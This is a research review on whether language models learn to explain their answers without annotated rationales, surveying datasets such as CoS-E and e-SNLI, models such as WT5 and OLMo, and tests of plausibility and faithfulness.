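# Self-rationalisation in language models: does the ability to explain arise without annotated rationales?

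## What self-rationalisation means and what would count as emergence

A self-rationalising language model answers a question and explains the answer in ordinary prose in the same output. Until about 2021, researchers got this behaviour by training a model to imitate explanations, often thousands of them, that people had written for one task. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) gave the need for so many human-written explanations as one reason few people used such models. Current chatbots explain themselves on almost any subject, often without being asked. Yet *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) observed that their developers typically do not train them on explanations annotated for the task at hand.

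The behaviour could come from explanations in ordinary text, from the sample responses developers train chatbots on, from rewards for correct answers, or from some mixture of these. Saying that the ability to explain "emerges" can mean several different things, and "without annotated explanations" can describe several different conditions.

### A question about hamburgers

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities.

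A *rationale* is free text that a model or a person offers as the reason for an answer. An *annotated rationale* is one that a person wrote for a specific dataset item and that developers use as training data. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), which adds such rationales to the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The annotator, who could see the correct answer, "have fun", wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

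Another kind of explanation, which *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) calls an extractive rationale, only marks words in the question. In the hamburger item, marking "friends" leaves out the step that makes the answer right, which is that people meet friends to enjoy themselves. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) uses this item to argue for free-text rationales for this reason.

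In self-rationalisation, one model generates both the answer and the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the output as a single sequence, a label token followed by the tokens of the explanation. Rajani and colleagues' system does not quite qualify, because one model generated the rationale and another used it to pick the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues later trained a single model, T5, to do both on the same items.

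### Which comes first

Call the question x, the answer y and the rationale r. The probability of a whole output factorises in two ways:

p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) p(r | x, y)  (answer, then rationale)

p(y, r | x) = p(r | x) p(y | x, r)  (rationale, then answer)

The two lines are algebraically equivalent, and any joint distribution satisfies both. They differ when a model generates the output from left to right, because each token can depend only on the tokens before it.

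Suppose the model writes "have fun because" and then a rationale r. It has already drawn the answer from p(y | x), which does not depend on r, so replacing the rationale with nonsense would not change the answer. If the model draws r first, the probability of an answer is an average over the rationales it might have written: p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(y | x, r), summing over r. A rationale about greasy food can then make the answer "indigestion" more likely. But if p(y | x, r) is the same for every r, the rationale has no effect on the answer even when it comes first.

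A rationale written before the answer is a *chain of thought*. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the rationale's position matters on mathematical word problems. Worked examples with the reasoning before the answer more than doubled the largest models' scores, while examples with the reasoning after the answer gave about the same scores as examples with no reasoning. This result may not carry over from mathematics to explanations of a judgement. On CommonsenseQA, where the hamburger question comes from, Wei and colleagues found only a minimal gain.

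Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, state that a rationale given after the answer cannot affect it under greedy decoding, in which the model picks the likeliest token at each step. A search that scored whole outputs could still favour an answer because a likelier rationale follows it. They also note that rationales in the prompt's worked examples do affect the answer, since they come before it. With examples that gave the answer first and then the rationale, the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 72.0% to 81.1% on a synthetic reading task but barely changed on two other tasks.

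Many current systems use both orders in one response. They write out reasoning, give an answer, and then explain that answer to the user. The answer can depend on the reasoning but not on the later explanation, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

### Where rationales can enter training

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage starts from the weights that the previous one left.

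| Stage | What the model learns to produce | How rationales can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The next token of a very large general text collection | Explanations that people wrote for one another, as in textbooks and forum answers |
| Mid-training | The next token of a smaller, selected mix | Worked solutions, and now often synthetic reasoning text |
| Instruction tuning | Desired responses to instructions | Sample responses that contain explanations, from people or from another model |
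| Reinforcement learning on answers | Correct final answers, sometimes in a set format | No sample rationales; only what the model itself writes on the way to an answer |

The *base model* is the model after pre-training and any mid-training. After instruction tuning, many developers add preference tuning, which trains the model towards the better of two responses and so can favour answers that include explanations.

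Reinforcement learning on answers affects rationales differently depending on whether they come before or after the answer. When the rationale comes first, training reinforces the rationales that more often lead to correct answers. When the answer y comes first, the reward depends only on y, so the expected gradient through p(r | x, y) is zero and training does not, on average, favour one rationale over another. Rationales written after the answer can still change, but only as a side effect, because the same weights produce both.

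*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The training stages are pre-training, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, though some variants go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), instruction tuning for the seven-billion-parameter "Think" model used about 2.3 million synthetic reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The developers removed the reasoning traces from the data for the sister model, "Instruct", but began its training from the weights of the instruction-tuned Think model. Anyone who inspected only the Instruct dataset would therefore miss the 2.3 million traces. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) records the same inheritance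 from stage to stage in the earlier OLMo 2.

### The same question with less and less help

At the level with the most supervision, a model trains on thousands of annotated rationales before it is tested on a new question like the hamburger one. The first version of CoS-E has 7,610 training items, each with one person's explanation. Rajani and colleagues ended the model's input either with "commonsense says", to get a rationale before the answer, or with the answer and "because", to get one after it.

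Marasović and colleagues reduced the number of training examples from thousands to 48 per task, with outputs in the form "[answer] because [explanation]". For the hamburger question, the output would be "have fun because" followed by a short sentence. They left CoS-E out of their benchmark because they considered it too noisy, and used a newer set of explanations for CommonsenseQA instead. Their method is still training and changes the model's weights.

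Placing a few *demonstrations* (solved examples) in the prompt does not change the model's weights. In one of Wei and colleagues' demonstrations for CommonsenseQA, the question is where Sammy might go to find people. The worked answer rules out the race track, the desert, the apartment and the roadblock, and chooses populated areas. A model given this example followed by the hamburger question can consider "tasty" and "indigestion" in the same way. People wrote these rationales too, but far fewer of them.

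The next case is a prompt with the hamburger question and an instruction to explain, but no sample rationale. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) states that instruction-tuned models can produce explanations from such a prompt, whereas base models, which have only been pre-trained, always need example explanations to produce coherent ones. A single base model that explained itself coherently without examples would refute the claim about base models.

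In the last case, the prompt contains only the question. If the model answers "have fun" and then explains why, it has given an *unprompted explanation*. Kunz and Kuhlmann studied this kind of behaviour in GPT-4's responses to a broad collection of instructions.

These levels measure only the help a model gets for this particular task, so a level with less help is not necessarily a purer test of emergence. A chatbot that explains the hamburger answer when given only the bare question has usually been through far more training than T5 had, and that training may have provided the help that the prompt leaves out.

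### Without which rationales?

"No annotated rationales for this task" is a weak condition, since a chatbot can meet it for the hamburger question even if its instruction tuning included human explanations for a hundred other tasks. A stricter condition excludes annotated rationales for every task. An even stricter one also excludes synthetic rationales, which carry over patterns from the models that generated them. Kunz and Kuhlmann note that developers use GPT-4's responses, including its explanations, to instruction-tune other models.

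The strictest condition is that training contains no explanations at all, and no ordinary language model comes near meeting it. Pre-training text contains a great many explanations "in the wild", as Kunz and Kuhlmann put it, and they hypothesise that models pick up the habits of human explanation from there. Testing this condition would require removing explanations from the pre-training text, and it is hard to say where the removal should stop, since so much everyday prose gives reasons for things. So self-rationalisation could arise without annotated rationales and still depend on human explanations.

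"Emergent" also has an older technical meaning, which describes an ability that appears only in larger models. Wei and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning emergent because it improved results only in models of around 100 billion parameters (weights). Their prompts contained rationales that people had written, so an ability can be emergent in this sense and still depend on human examples.

### Three claims about the ability

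The claim that the ability to explain emerges may mean that the model can produce explanations, that it produces them unprompted, or that the explanations are faithful. Evidence for one of these gives little support to the others.

Showing that a model can explain requires new questions, a record of what its training and prompt contained, and a judgement of its explanations. The usual standard is *plausibility*, which is how well a rationale justifies the answer in people's judgement. Marasović and colleagues asked three raters per item whether the explanation justified the answer, and scored "yes" as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a model that gives no explanation under one prompt may give one under another, or after *prefilling*, where the experimenter writes the first tokens of the response and the model continues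 from there. Drawing out a behaviour in this way, without changing the model's weights, is called *elicitation*.

Overlap scores are a poor substitute for raters. BLEU, the best known, counts the short word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text. "People enjoy each other's company over a meal" explains the hamburger answer well but would score close to zero against the annotator's sentence. Rajani and colleagues reported a BLEU score of 4.1 out of 100 for a model trained on CoS-E and 0.8 for models without that training. The difference shows that training moved the wording towards the annotators', but the 0.8 does not prove that a model without that training cannot explain. Human ratings are not conclusive either. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that people explain the same decision in different ways, so comparing an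 explanation with a single human reference penalises valid alternatives.

Testing the claim that a model explains *unprompted* means measuring how often it does so on a sample of prompts that do not ask for explanations, with a rule for what counts as an explanation. Kunz and Kuhlmann had three raters mark whether each response contained an explanation, and whether they would have explained the answer themselves if a friend had asked. The second judgement gives a rough human baseline. The rate in a finished product does not show which stage of training produced the behaviour, and little is public about GPT-4's training. Identifying the stage requires testing the same model on the same prompts before and after it.

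*Faithfulness* is how accurately a rationale reflects what determined the model's answer. Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the rationale, from explanatory faithfulness, where the rationale describes what determined the answer. A rationale can be explanatorily faithful whether it comes before or after the answer, but it can be causally faithful only if it comes before.

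Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires changing the input and seeing how the answer changes. Suppose a model is asked about people eating a hamburger with friends and answers "have fun", but switches to "indigestion" when the question says they are eating hurriedly. If nothing else differed, the word "hurriedly" caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. An explanation that greasy food upsets the stomach would be plausible but would leave out what changed the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions the inserted factor if and only if the factor changed the decision. Without the "only if" condition, a model could meet the definition by repeating the whole question every time.

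In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour more accurately after reading its explanations, which corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions for the best models. So explanations can carry real information about how a model behaves, but their plausibility doesn't show how much. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines explanations in which a model edits a text to change its own decision. Prompting with rationales brought the edits closer to what people would point to but made them less faithful.

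Annotated rationales could not have shown whether a model's explanations are faithful. The sentence about a good time records how one person who could see the correct answer justified it. Whether it also describes why a given model chose "have fun" depends on that model, and, as Cheah and colleagues point out, nobody can write correct faithfulness labels once and reuse them for the next model.

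## Training models on explanations written by people

Researchers have mostly stopped training models to imitate annotated explanations. The experiments still matter because the researchers knew how many annotated explanations each model had seen and could reduce that number to test how much the model depended on them.

### Half a million explanations for one task

*e-SNLI* (Camburu et al., 2018) added explanations written by annotators to the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). Each of SNLI's roughly 570,000 items pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. For example, one item pairs the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" with a hypothesis in which an adult walks away empty-handed. The annotator explained the "contradiction" label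 by writing, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

The 6,325 annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw a pair and its correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, and then wrote an explanation that used at least half of the highlighted words. The software rejected explanations of fewer than three words and copies of either sentence. Camburu and colleagues also asked for explanations that made sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women". They collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

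None of their models started from a pre-trained language model. The main one used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, to turn the premise and the hypothesis into vectors u and v. A classifier predicted the label from u, v, |u − v| and the elementwise product u ⊙ v. A second LSTM then generated the explanation from the same features, with the predicted label as its first word. Training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

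L = α L(label) + (1 − α) L(explanation), with α = 0.6

This model was almost as accurate as the same network without explanations, labelling 83.96% of test pairs correctly compared with 84.01%. But its explanations were poor. Camburu and colleagues read the first 100 test items and gave partial credit where an explanation made only some of the necessary points. They scored 34.68% of the explanations as correct among the 80 items that the model had labelled correctly.

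Camburu and colleagues also built models that wrote the explanation first and predicted the label from the explanation alone. The share of correct explanations rose to 49.8%, and to 64.27% with attention, which lets the network draw on individual words of the input. Label accuracy fell to about 81.7%. This is weak evidence that explaining first produces better explanations, because they chose the answer-first model for its label accuracy and the explanation-first models for how well they predicted the annotators' text.

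Even after training on more than half a million examples with human explanations, the best of these models, which had no pre-training, wrongly explained over a third of items similar to those it was trained on. Explanations were much worse for unfamiliar kinds of text. SNLI's premises are photo captions, while MultiNLI, a later dataset for the same task, draws on many genres of speech and writing. When the answer-first model labelled a MultiNLI pair correctly, only 1.92% of its explanations were correct, and most were nonsense or off topic.

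### A pre-trained model with and without the explanations

Rajani and colleagues had far fewer explanations, the 7,610 in the first version of CoS-E, but they began with GPT, an early pre-trained language model from OpenAI. In their system, CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), GPT generated an explanation after the words "commonsense says", and BERT, a pre-trained model from Google, used it to pick the answer.

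BERT alone answered 63.8% of the development questions correctly. Adding the human explanations to its training data, but not to the test questions, raised this to 65.5%. With GPT's explanations in both training and testing, accuracy reached 72.6%. The classifier depended on the text it received. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 explanations to be misleading, accuracy on those items fell from 60% to 30%.

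It is less clear that the gain came from the reasoning in the explanations. GPT's text also gave BERT information from a second pre-trained model, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The gain disappeared on version 1.11 of CommonsenseQA, which has five choices per question instead of the first version's three. CAGE scored 55.7% on that version's test set, and BERT alone scored 56.7%. For many of the questions CAGE got wrong, the explanation contained the right answer but BERT didn't use it.

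For the question of emergence, the most interesting number is the baseline, the BLEU score of 0.8 for GPT without fine-tuning on rationales, against 4.1 with it. The way researchers calculate BLEU shows why so low a score is hard to interpret:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference text, and B is a penalty for output that is too short. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, but a single sentence shows the problem. "People enjoy each other's company over a meal" shares only the word "a" with the annotator's sentence about the hamburger, and no two-word sequence. So p₂ is zero, which makes the score zero unless the software smooths the counts.

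Two other results show how poorly BLEU can measure the quality of explanations. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) wrote their own explanations for CoS-E questions and scored 0.51, lower than GPT's 0.8, but this doesn't show that their explanations were bad. (They used version 1.11, and their BLEU settings may have differed, so the exact ordering means little.) On e-SNLI, BLEU overrated a model's explanations. Camburu and colleagues' answer-first model scored 22.40 against two human references, almost the same as the 22.51 for a third annotator's explanations, yet about two thirds of the model's explanations they checked by hand were wrong.

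GPT may therefore have scored 0.8 because it had nothing sensible to say, because the prompt failed to draw it out, or because it explained in other words. An early model like GPT may well have explained badly, but showing that would take human ratings, and Rajani and colleagues' raters judged only the annotators' explanations and the fine-tuned model's. When shown only an explanation, the raters could guess the answer it was written for 42% of the time for the fine-tuned model and 52% of the time for the annotators.

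### One word to request an explanation

Narang and colleagues did away with the separate components. They started from T5, a pre-trained Google model that handles every task as text in and text out, and called their version WT5, for "Why, T5?". To train T5 to judge a film review, its developers put "sentiment:" before the review and used the single word "negative" or "positive" as the target. Narang and colleagues changed this recipe in two places:

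1. They put the word "explain" in front of the input, so that it began "explain sentiment:" and continued with the review.
2. They added the reason to the target, which became "negative explanation: the acting was terrible".

Items without an annotated explanation kept the old format, so a single model could learn from both kinds of item. At test time, the word "explain" in the input determined whether the model gave an explanation. The model gave its answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not influence the answer.

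Narang and colleagues had five raters judge each of 100 explanations per dataset, and counted an explanation as good if most of the raters said it supported the label. For e-SNLI, 90% of the explanations from the largest WT5 model, with 11 billion parameters, were good, compared with 78% of the annotators' own. For CoS-E, the figures were 30% and 16%.

WT5 outscored the annotators whose explanations it was trained on, which suggests that some of its ability came from elsewhere. Pre-training probably did help, since T5 could already write fluent English and many of the annotators' explanations were careless. But Narang and colleagues were cautious about the high scores. WT5 also beat their own handwritten explanations on BLEU, which they attributed to the model having learned the datasets' quirks.

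### A hundred explanations, or none for the task

In a more revealing experiment, Narang and colleagues removed most of the explanations from the training data but kept all the labels. On e-SNLI, BLEU fell gradually as they removed explanations. With only 100 left, about one for every 5,500 training pairs, the 11-billion-parameter WT5 still scored above 27.6, the best result from Camburu and colleagues' models, which were trained on all the explanations. On CoS-E, BLEU stayed flat down to 100 explanations. Narang and colleagues read some of the resulting explanations and found them about as good as those from the model trained on the full set.

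A hundred annotated explanations are too few to teach a model what balloons contain or why nobody naps while bowling, but they are enough to teach it to write "explanation:" after the label, followed by a short sentence of a certain kind. WT5 therefore probably had most of what it needed to explain in its weights already, and mainly learned from the annotated explanations when to use that ability and in what form.

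The same study's results on extractive explanations, which copy the relevant passages from the input, support this. On Movie Reviews, explanation quality fell almost to zero as the number of annotated examples approached 100. On MultiRC, WT5 did reasonably well with 10,000 examples but scored zero with fewer. A hundred examples were enough to teach T5 to write short free-text reasons, but not to extract passages. This may be because free-text reasons resemble ordinary prose far more than lists of copied passages do. Narang and colleagues suggested instead that producing many passages takes more supervision than producing one explanation, and their data fit both accounts.

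The case for prior ability also has some weak points. On CoS-E, the comparison model's explanations satisfied raters only 30% of the time, so it was not hard to match. The experiment never used fewer than 100 training explanations, so it did not test whether a model could explain without any.

T5's developers had mixed labelled tasks into its training, so it was not a pure base model either. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) states that the default T5 had already trained on all of SNLI. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) instead lists four other sets, including MultiNLI. Either way, T5 had already practised judging whether one sentence follows from another, though these labelled sets contained no explanations. Some of the ability that WT5 brought to e-SNLI may have come from that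 practice and not from general text.

Narang and colleagues came closer to the case of no annotated explanations by testing WT5 on datasets for which it had been given none. They trained it on e-SNLI with explanations and on MultiNLI with labels only, then put "explain" in front of MultiNLI items. Raters accepted 82% of the explanations, compared with 1.92% for Camburu and colleagues' network.

The two numbers are not strictly comparable. WT5, unlike the older network, had trained on MultiNLI's labels. Camburu and colleagues also graded the explanations themselves, while Narang and colleagues relied on a majority of crowd raters. Still, the difference in grading probably can't account for a gap of 80 percentage points. Both models had learned from the same human explanations, so WT5's ability to explain sentences from new genres must have come largely from its size, its pre-training and its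 training on labels.

Narang and colleagues then tried a different task. They trained WT5 on e-SNLI with explanations and on CoS-E questions with answers only, then had it explain its answers to CoS-E questions. It did so for most questions, but only after they had made the inputs for the two tasks look more alike. They replaced the "cos_e" tag with "nli" and "question:" with "premise:", and added a list of three answer choices to every e-SNLI item. When they left out either change, WT5 did not learn to explain CoS-E answers.

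The WT5 paper includes a few of the better results, selected by hand. When asked which helium-filled rubber toy would make a child happy, WT5 answered "balloon" and explained, "balloon is a toy filled with helium." When asked where to get a bass fiddle, it answered "music store" and explained that a bass fiddle is an instrument, which is true but only partly explains the answer. The paper reports no ratings for this test, so the examples show that such transfer can happen but not how well it works.

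WT5 could evidently form a sentence about balloons that served as a reason, but the word "explain" produced such sentences only when the rest of the input was made to look like e-SNLI. Its habit of explaining was therefore narrower than its knowledge. The test is also "without annotated rationales" only in the weakest sense. WT5 was trained on no rationales for CoS-E but on more than half a million for another task, and those may have taught it something general about giving reasons.

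### One model or two

While self-rationalising models like WT5 were spreading, other researchers preferred pipelines, in which one model writes a rationale and a separate model predicts the answer from that rationale alone. Pipelines were attractive because the answer has to depend on the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues used T5 models with 220 million parameters to test whether pipelines suit free-text explanations.

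They trained one model to write rationales from the question alone, and a joint model to write the answer followed by a rationale. A third model, trained on human rationales, then predicted the answer from each generated rationale without the question. For CoS-E, its input also included the answer choices. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Human rationales | Joint model's rationales | Rationale-only model's rationales |
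|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67 | 90.52 | 89.11 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84 | 62.00 | 53.47 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63 | 53.15 | 45.45 |

The joint model's rationales pointed to the correct answer more often than the rationale-only model's on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that this is because a model can hardly justify an answer it hasn't chosen. The rationale-only model has to choose an answer implicitly, and it was not trained on which answers were correct.

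Pipelines also discard information. In the hamburger example, the answering model has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" after reading only that a hamburger with friends indicates a good time. Giving the answering model the question as well as the human rationale raised accuracy by 12.21 percentage points on CoS-E v1.11. On e-SNLI the gain was only 1.05 points, probably because Camburu and colleagues had asked for self-contained explanations.

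None of the generated rationales were especially good. Wiegreffe and colleagues scored rationales by how much more accurately a model answered when it saw the rationale and the question than when it saw only the question. On CoS-E v1.0, human rationales raised accuracy by 21.26 percentage points, while the joint model's rationales lowered it by 6.21 and the rationale-only model's by 12.11. The answering model had trained on human rationales, many of which reveal the answer, so it had probably learned to rely too much on rationales. CAGE's classifier had trained on generated explanations, which may be why they helped it on the same version of the dataset.

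A joint model's rationales can improve without reflecting how it reaches its answers. The model might learn to answer and to imitate annotators as two separate skills within one network. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests for this possibility.

The *robustness equivalence* test adds random noise to the numerical representation of the input and checks whether the answer and the rationale degrade together. If one stayed stable while the other degraded, the two could not be closely linked. On the hamburger question, T5 answered "have fun", with a sensible rationale, at noise variances of 0, 5, 10 and 15. At 20 both failed, and the rationale read "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across CoS-E v1.0, answer accuracy dropped most steeply between 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20.

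The *feature importance agreement* test checks whether the answer and the rationale depend on the same words. The gradient of an output with respect to an input word measures how strongly a tiny change to that word would affect the output. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to rank the words by their importance for the answer. They masked the top 10%, 20% or 30%, retrained the model on the masked data and measured how much worse the rationales became. They then did the reverse, masking the words most important for the rationale and measuring answer accuracy. In both cases, masking these words reduced performance more than masking random ones.

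T5 passed both tests on all three datasets, but Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the tested properties as necessary for faithfulness, not sufficient. The same network produces the label and the rationale from the same input, so heavy noise could degrade both even if the rationale were made up. A made-up reason for the answer "have fun" would also depend on the words "friends" and "hamburger".

Ross and colleagues tested whether learning to give human reasons leads a model to base its decisions on better reasons. They trained six models of 140 to 774 million parameters, with and without human rationales, and tested them on items where common shortcuts fail. In SNLI, one such shortcut is the word "sleeping", which strongly predicts the label "contradiction" regardless of the premise. Training on rationales sometimes reduced the models' reliance on shortcuts when data was scarce, but tended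 to increase that reliance when data was plentiful. Evidently, a model can learn to produce the annotators' reasons without using them to decide its answers.

### What the annotators wrote

These experiments depended on explanations written by annotators, many of which were poor. Camburu and colleagues found that many e-SNLI explanations only inserted the two sentences into a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". They compiled a list of these templates, searched the whole dataset for close matches and had workers rewrite the 11% of explanations that matched. From a sample of 1,000 explanations, they estimated the remaining error rate at 9.62%.

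*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 explanation datasets, cites a later finding by Camburu and colleagues that e-SNLI's explanations still largely follow 28 templates, each tied to a label, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. Wiegreffe and Marasović don't regard this as a defect in itself, since the task repeatedly calls for the same few kinds of reason.

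Templates in the human explanations make it harder to measure whether a model can explain, because a model that has learned them will produce something that looks like an explanation and scores well on BLEU. The templates also reveal the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that recovered the correct label from the human explanation alone 96.83% of the time, so an explanation can clearly indicate the right label without containing a good reason for it.

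CoS-E was much worse. In version 1.11, 529 different items have the same explanation, "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", and Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect that a single annotator wrote them all. Narang and colleagues found a question about what a girl thought boys had. The answer was "cooties", and the explanation was "american horror comedy film directed".

Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted all 1,221 explanations in the development set of version 1.11. They found that 88.45% added no background knowledge that would help someone understand the answer. About half of these gave the answer away, and the rest did not. One annotator, explaining why "lots of space" was the answer to a question about why a person would like a large house, wrote, "This word is most relevant".

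More careful collection helped. ECQA, a later set of explanations for the same questions, also says why the wrong choices are wrong. When Sun and colleagues had crowd raters compare the two sets on 120 questions, the raters found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of ECQA's explanations and 30.0% of CoS-E's. (The raters were evidently more generous to CoS-E than Sun and colleagues had been.)

By 2021, it was no longer obvious that people paid to write explanations wrote better ones than a language model. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) showed raters a crowd worker's explanation next to one from GPT-3, an OpenAI model without instruction tuning. GPT-3 was given the correct answer and a prompt with 8 to 24 examples carefully written by the researchers. Raters preferred GPT-3's explanation to CoS-E's in 78.9%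 of cases and CoS-E's in 7.2%. GPT-3 and ECQA were nearly tied, while e-SNLI's explanations had a modest lead over GPT-3's, at 49.6% to 40.7%.

Training on CoS-E taught models to imitate text that often isn't an explanation, so we can learn almost nothing about a model's ability to explain from a low score against it. Even careful annotators were justifying labels that someone else had chosen, and Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that if an annotator doubts the label, the explanation may be no better than a guess.

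### How many examples are enough

Developers of large chatbots no longer rely on a separate set of annotated explanations for each task, although some have reused datasets such as e-SNLI in instruction tuning. Supervised training on explanations is now used mainly in research on smaller open models, where the training data is public and it is practical to run hundreds of variants. Yang and colleagues cited both reasons for choosing T5-Large and OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. OLMo is more useful for studying whether the ability to explain arises without annotated rationales because, unlike T5, it had not been fine-tuned on curated inference datasets.

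Yang and colleagues trained about 700 models, each on either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose explanations GPT-3 wrote. Most models trained on between 1 and 128 examples for each of the three labels, and a few trained on a full dataset. The researchers then tested the models on 19 other datasets, which covered sentence inference, checking real-world claims against evidence, and detecting made-up content in automatic summaries.

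For 13 of the models, crowd workers judged explanations from three of the new datasets, one for each kind of task. They scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how well it justified the label. The table compares models trained on a small selection of examples with models trained on all of the examples.

| Model and source of explanations | Small selection (examples per label) | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|
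| T5-Large, e-SNLI | 0.679 (64) | 0.678 |
| T5-Large, e-FEVER | 0.631 (64) | 0.653 |
| OLMo-7B, e-SNLI | 0.643 (128) | 0.408 |
| OLMo-7B, e-FEVER | 0.631 (16) | 0.656 |

T5-Large explained unfamiliar items as well after training on 192 e-SNLI examples as after training on the whole dataset, which is nearly 3,000 times larger. With 48 examples, the number per task that Marasović and colleagues had used in their benchmark for few-example training, OLMo came within 0.025 of its score from training on all of e-FEVER. On e-SNLI, training on the full dataset made OLMo's explanations much worse. Yang and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, meaning that long training on one narrow task damaged an ability OLMo already had.

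The comparison makes all of the models look somewhat better than they are, because Yang and colleagues chose models for human rating that predicted labels well and showed raters only explanations of correct answers. Even so, an average score of 0.67 corresponds to only a "weak yes". The models explained longer inputs less well, and raters gave the lowest scores to explanations about news summaries, where the source article runs to hundreds of words.

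OLMo's accuracy on labels kept rising with more examples, up to 128 per label, but raters scored its explanations almost the same at 16 and at 128 (0.631 and 0.639 with e-FEVER). Models trained on e-SNLI generally gave better explanations than models trained on e-FEVER, which were more accurate on labels. Yang and colleagues' method of selecting examples mattered less than the dataset, though filtering out poor explanations first seemed to help.

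OLMo failed to learn the task from only one or two examples per label. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the output format they required, which was JSON, a structured data format, with fixed names for the label and the explanation. If those names were missing, their software recorded no answer and no explanation, whatever the model had written. A model that could explain well in plain prose would have failed in the same way, so the result may not show the minimum supervision a model needs.

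## Explaining after a handful of examples

Marasović and colleagues also found that a small training set could be enough with one format but not with another. Their benchmark, FEB (Few Explanations Benchmark), has four tasks, in each of which the model makes a judgement and then explains it. Two tasks use items from e-SNLI and ECQA. In ComVE, the model picks the more nonsensical of two sentences, and in SBIC it decides whether a post is offensive. For each task, the researchers drew 60 random splits of the data, each with 48 training examples and up to 350 test examples, because results from so little training data vary with the choice of examples.

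### Forty-eight examples in a familiar format

The output always had the form "[answer] because [explanation]", but the researchers tried several formats for the input. In one, T5 had to fill the gaps on either side of "because", much as it had filled gaps in text during pre-training. After 48 examples in this format, the smallest T5 they tested scored 49.0% on ComVE, slightly worse than guessing. The score rose to 67.3% when they instead rephrased each task as a short question for UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training on many question-answering datasets. Even adding the labels "premise:" and "hypothesis:" before the two sentences of an e-SNLI item raised UnifiedQA's accuracy from 40.7% to 75.0%.

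The best format for e-SNLI, at 79.2%, was the one that T5's developers had used for the most similar task in its earlier training. The 48 examples evidently worked best when they resembled a task the model had already been trained on with many labelled items. Yang and colleagues saw the same advantage on e-FEVER, where T5's label accuracy levelled off after two examples per label and OLMo's did not. FEB therefore shows how few explanations a model needs when it has already been trained extensively to give answers.

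Raters then judged explanations of correct answers from models of several sizes. The table gives the explanations' average plausibility scores, multiplied by 100. The two smaller models are versions of T5 for e-SNLI and of UnifiedQA for the other tasks.

| Task | 200 million parameters | 2.8 billion | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 16.7 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
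| ECQA | 25.5 | 34.2 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| ComVE | 13.8 | 33.4 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| SBIC | 58.0 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 |

With the same number of training examples, the 2.8-billion-parameter models scored on average 14.8 points higher than the smallest ones. Their average was 43.4, compared with 50.6 for GPT-3 and about 76 for people.

The SBIC scores overstate the models' ability to explain. Every inoffensive post in the dataset has the same explanation, "This post does not imply anything offensive", which a model can memorise from a few examples, and raters gave it more than 90 points. For offensive posts alone, the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 33.8, GPT-3 52.6 and people 64.9. Using these scores for SBIC lowers the overall averages to about 36, 46 and 73 respectively.

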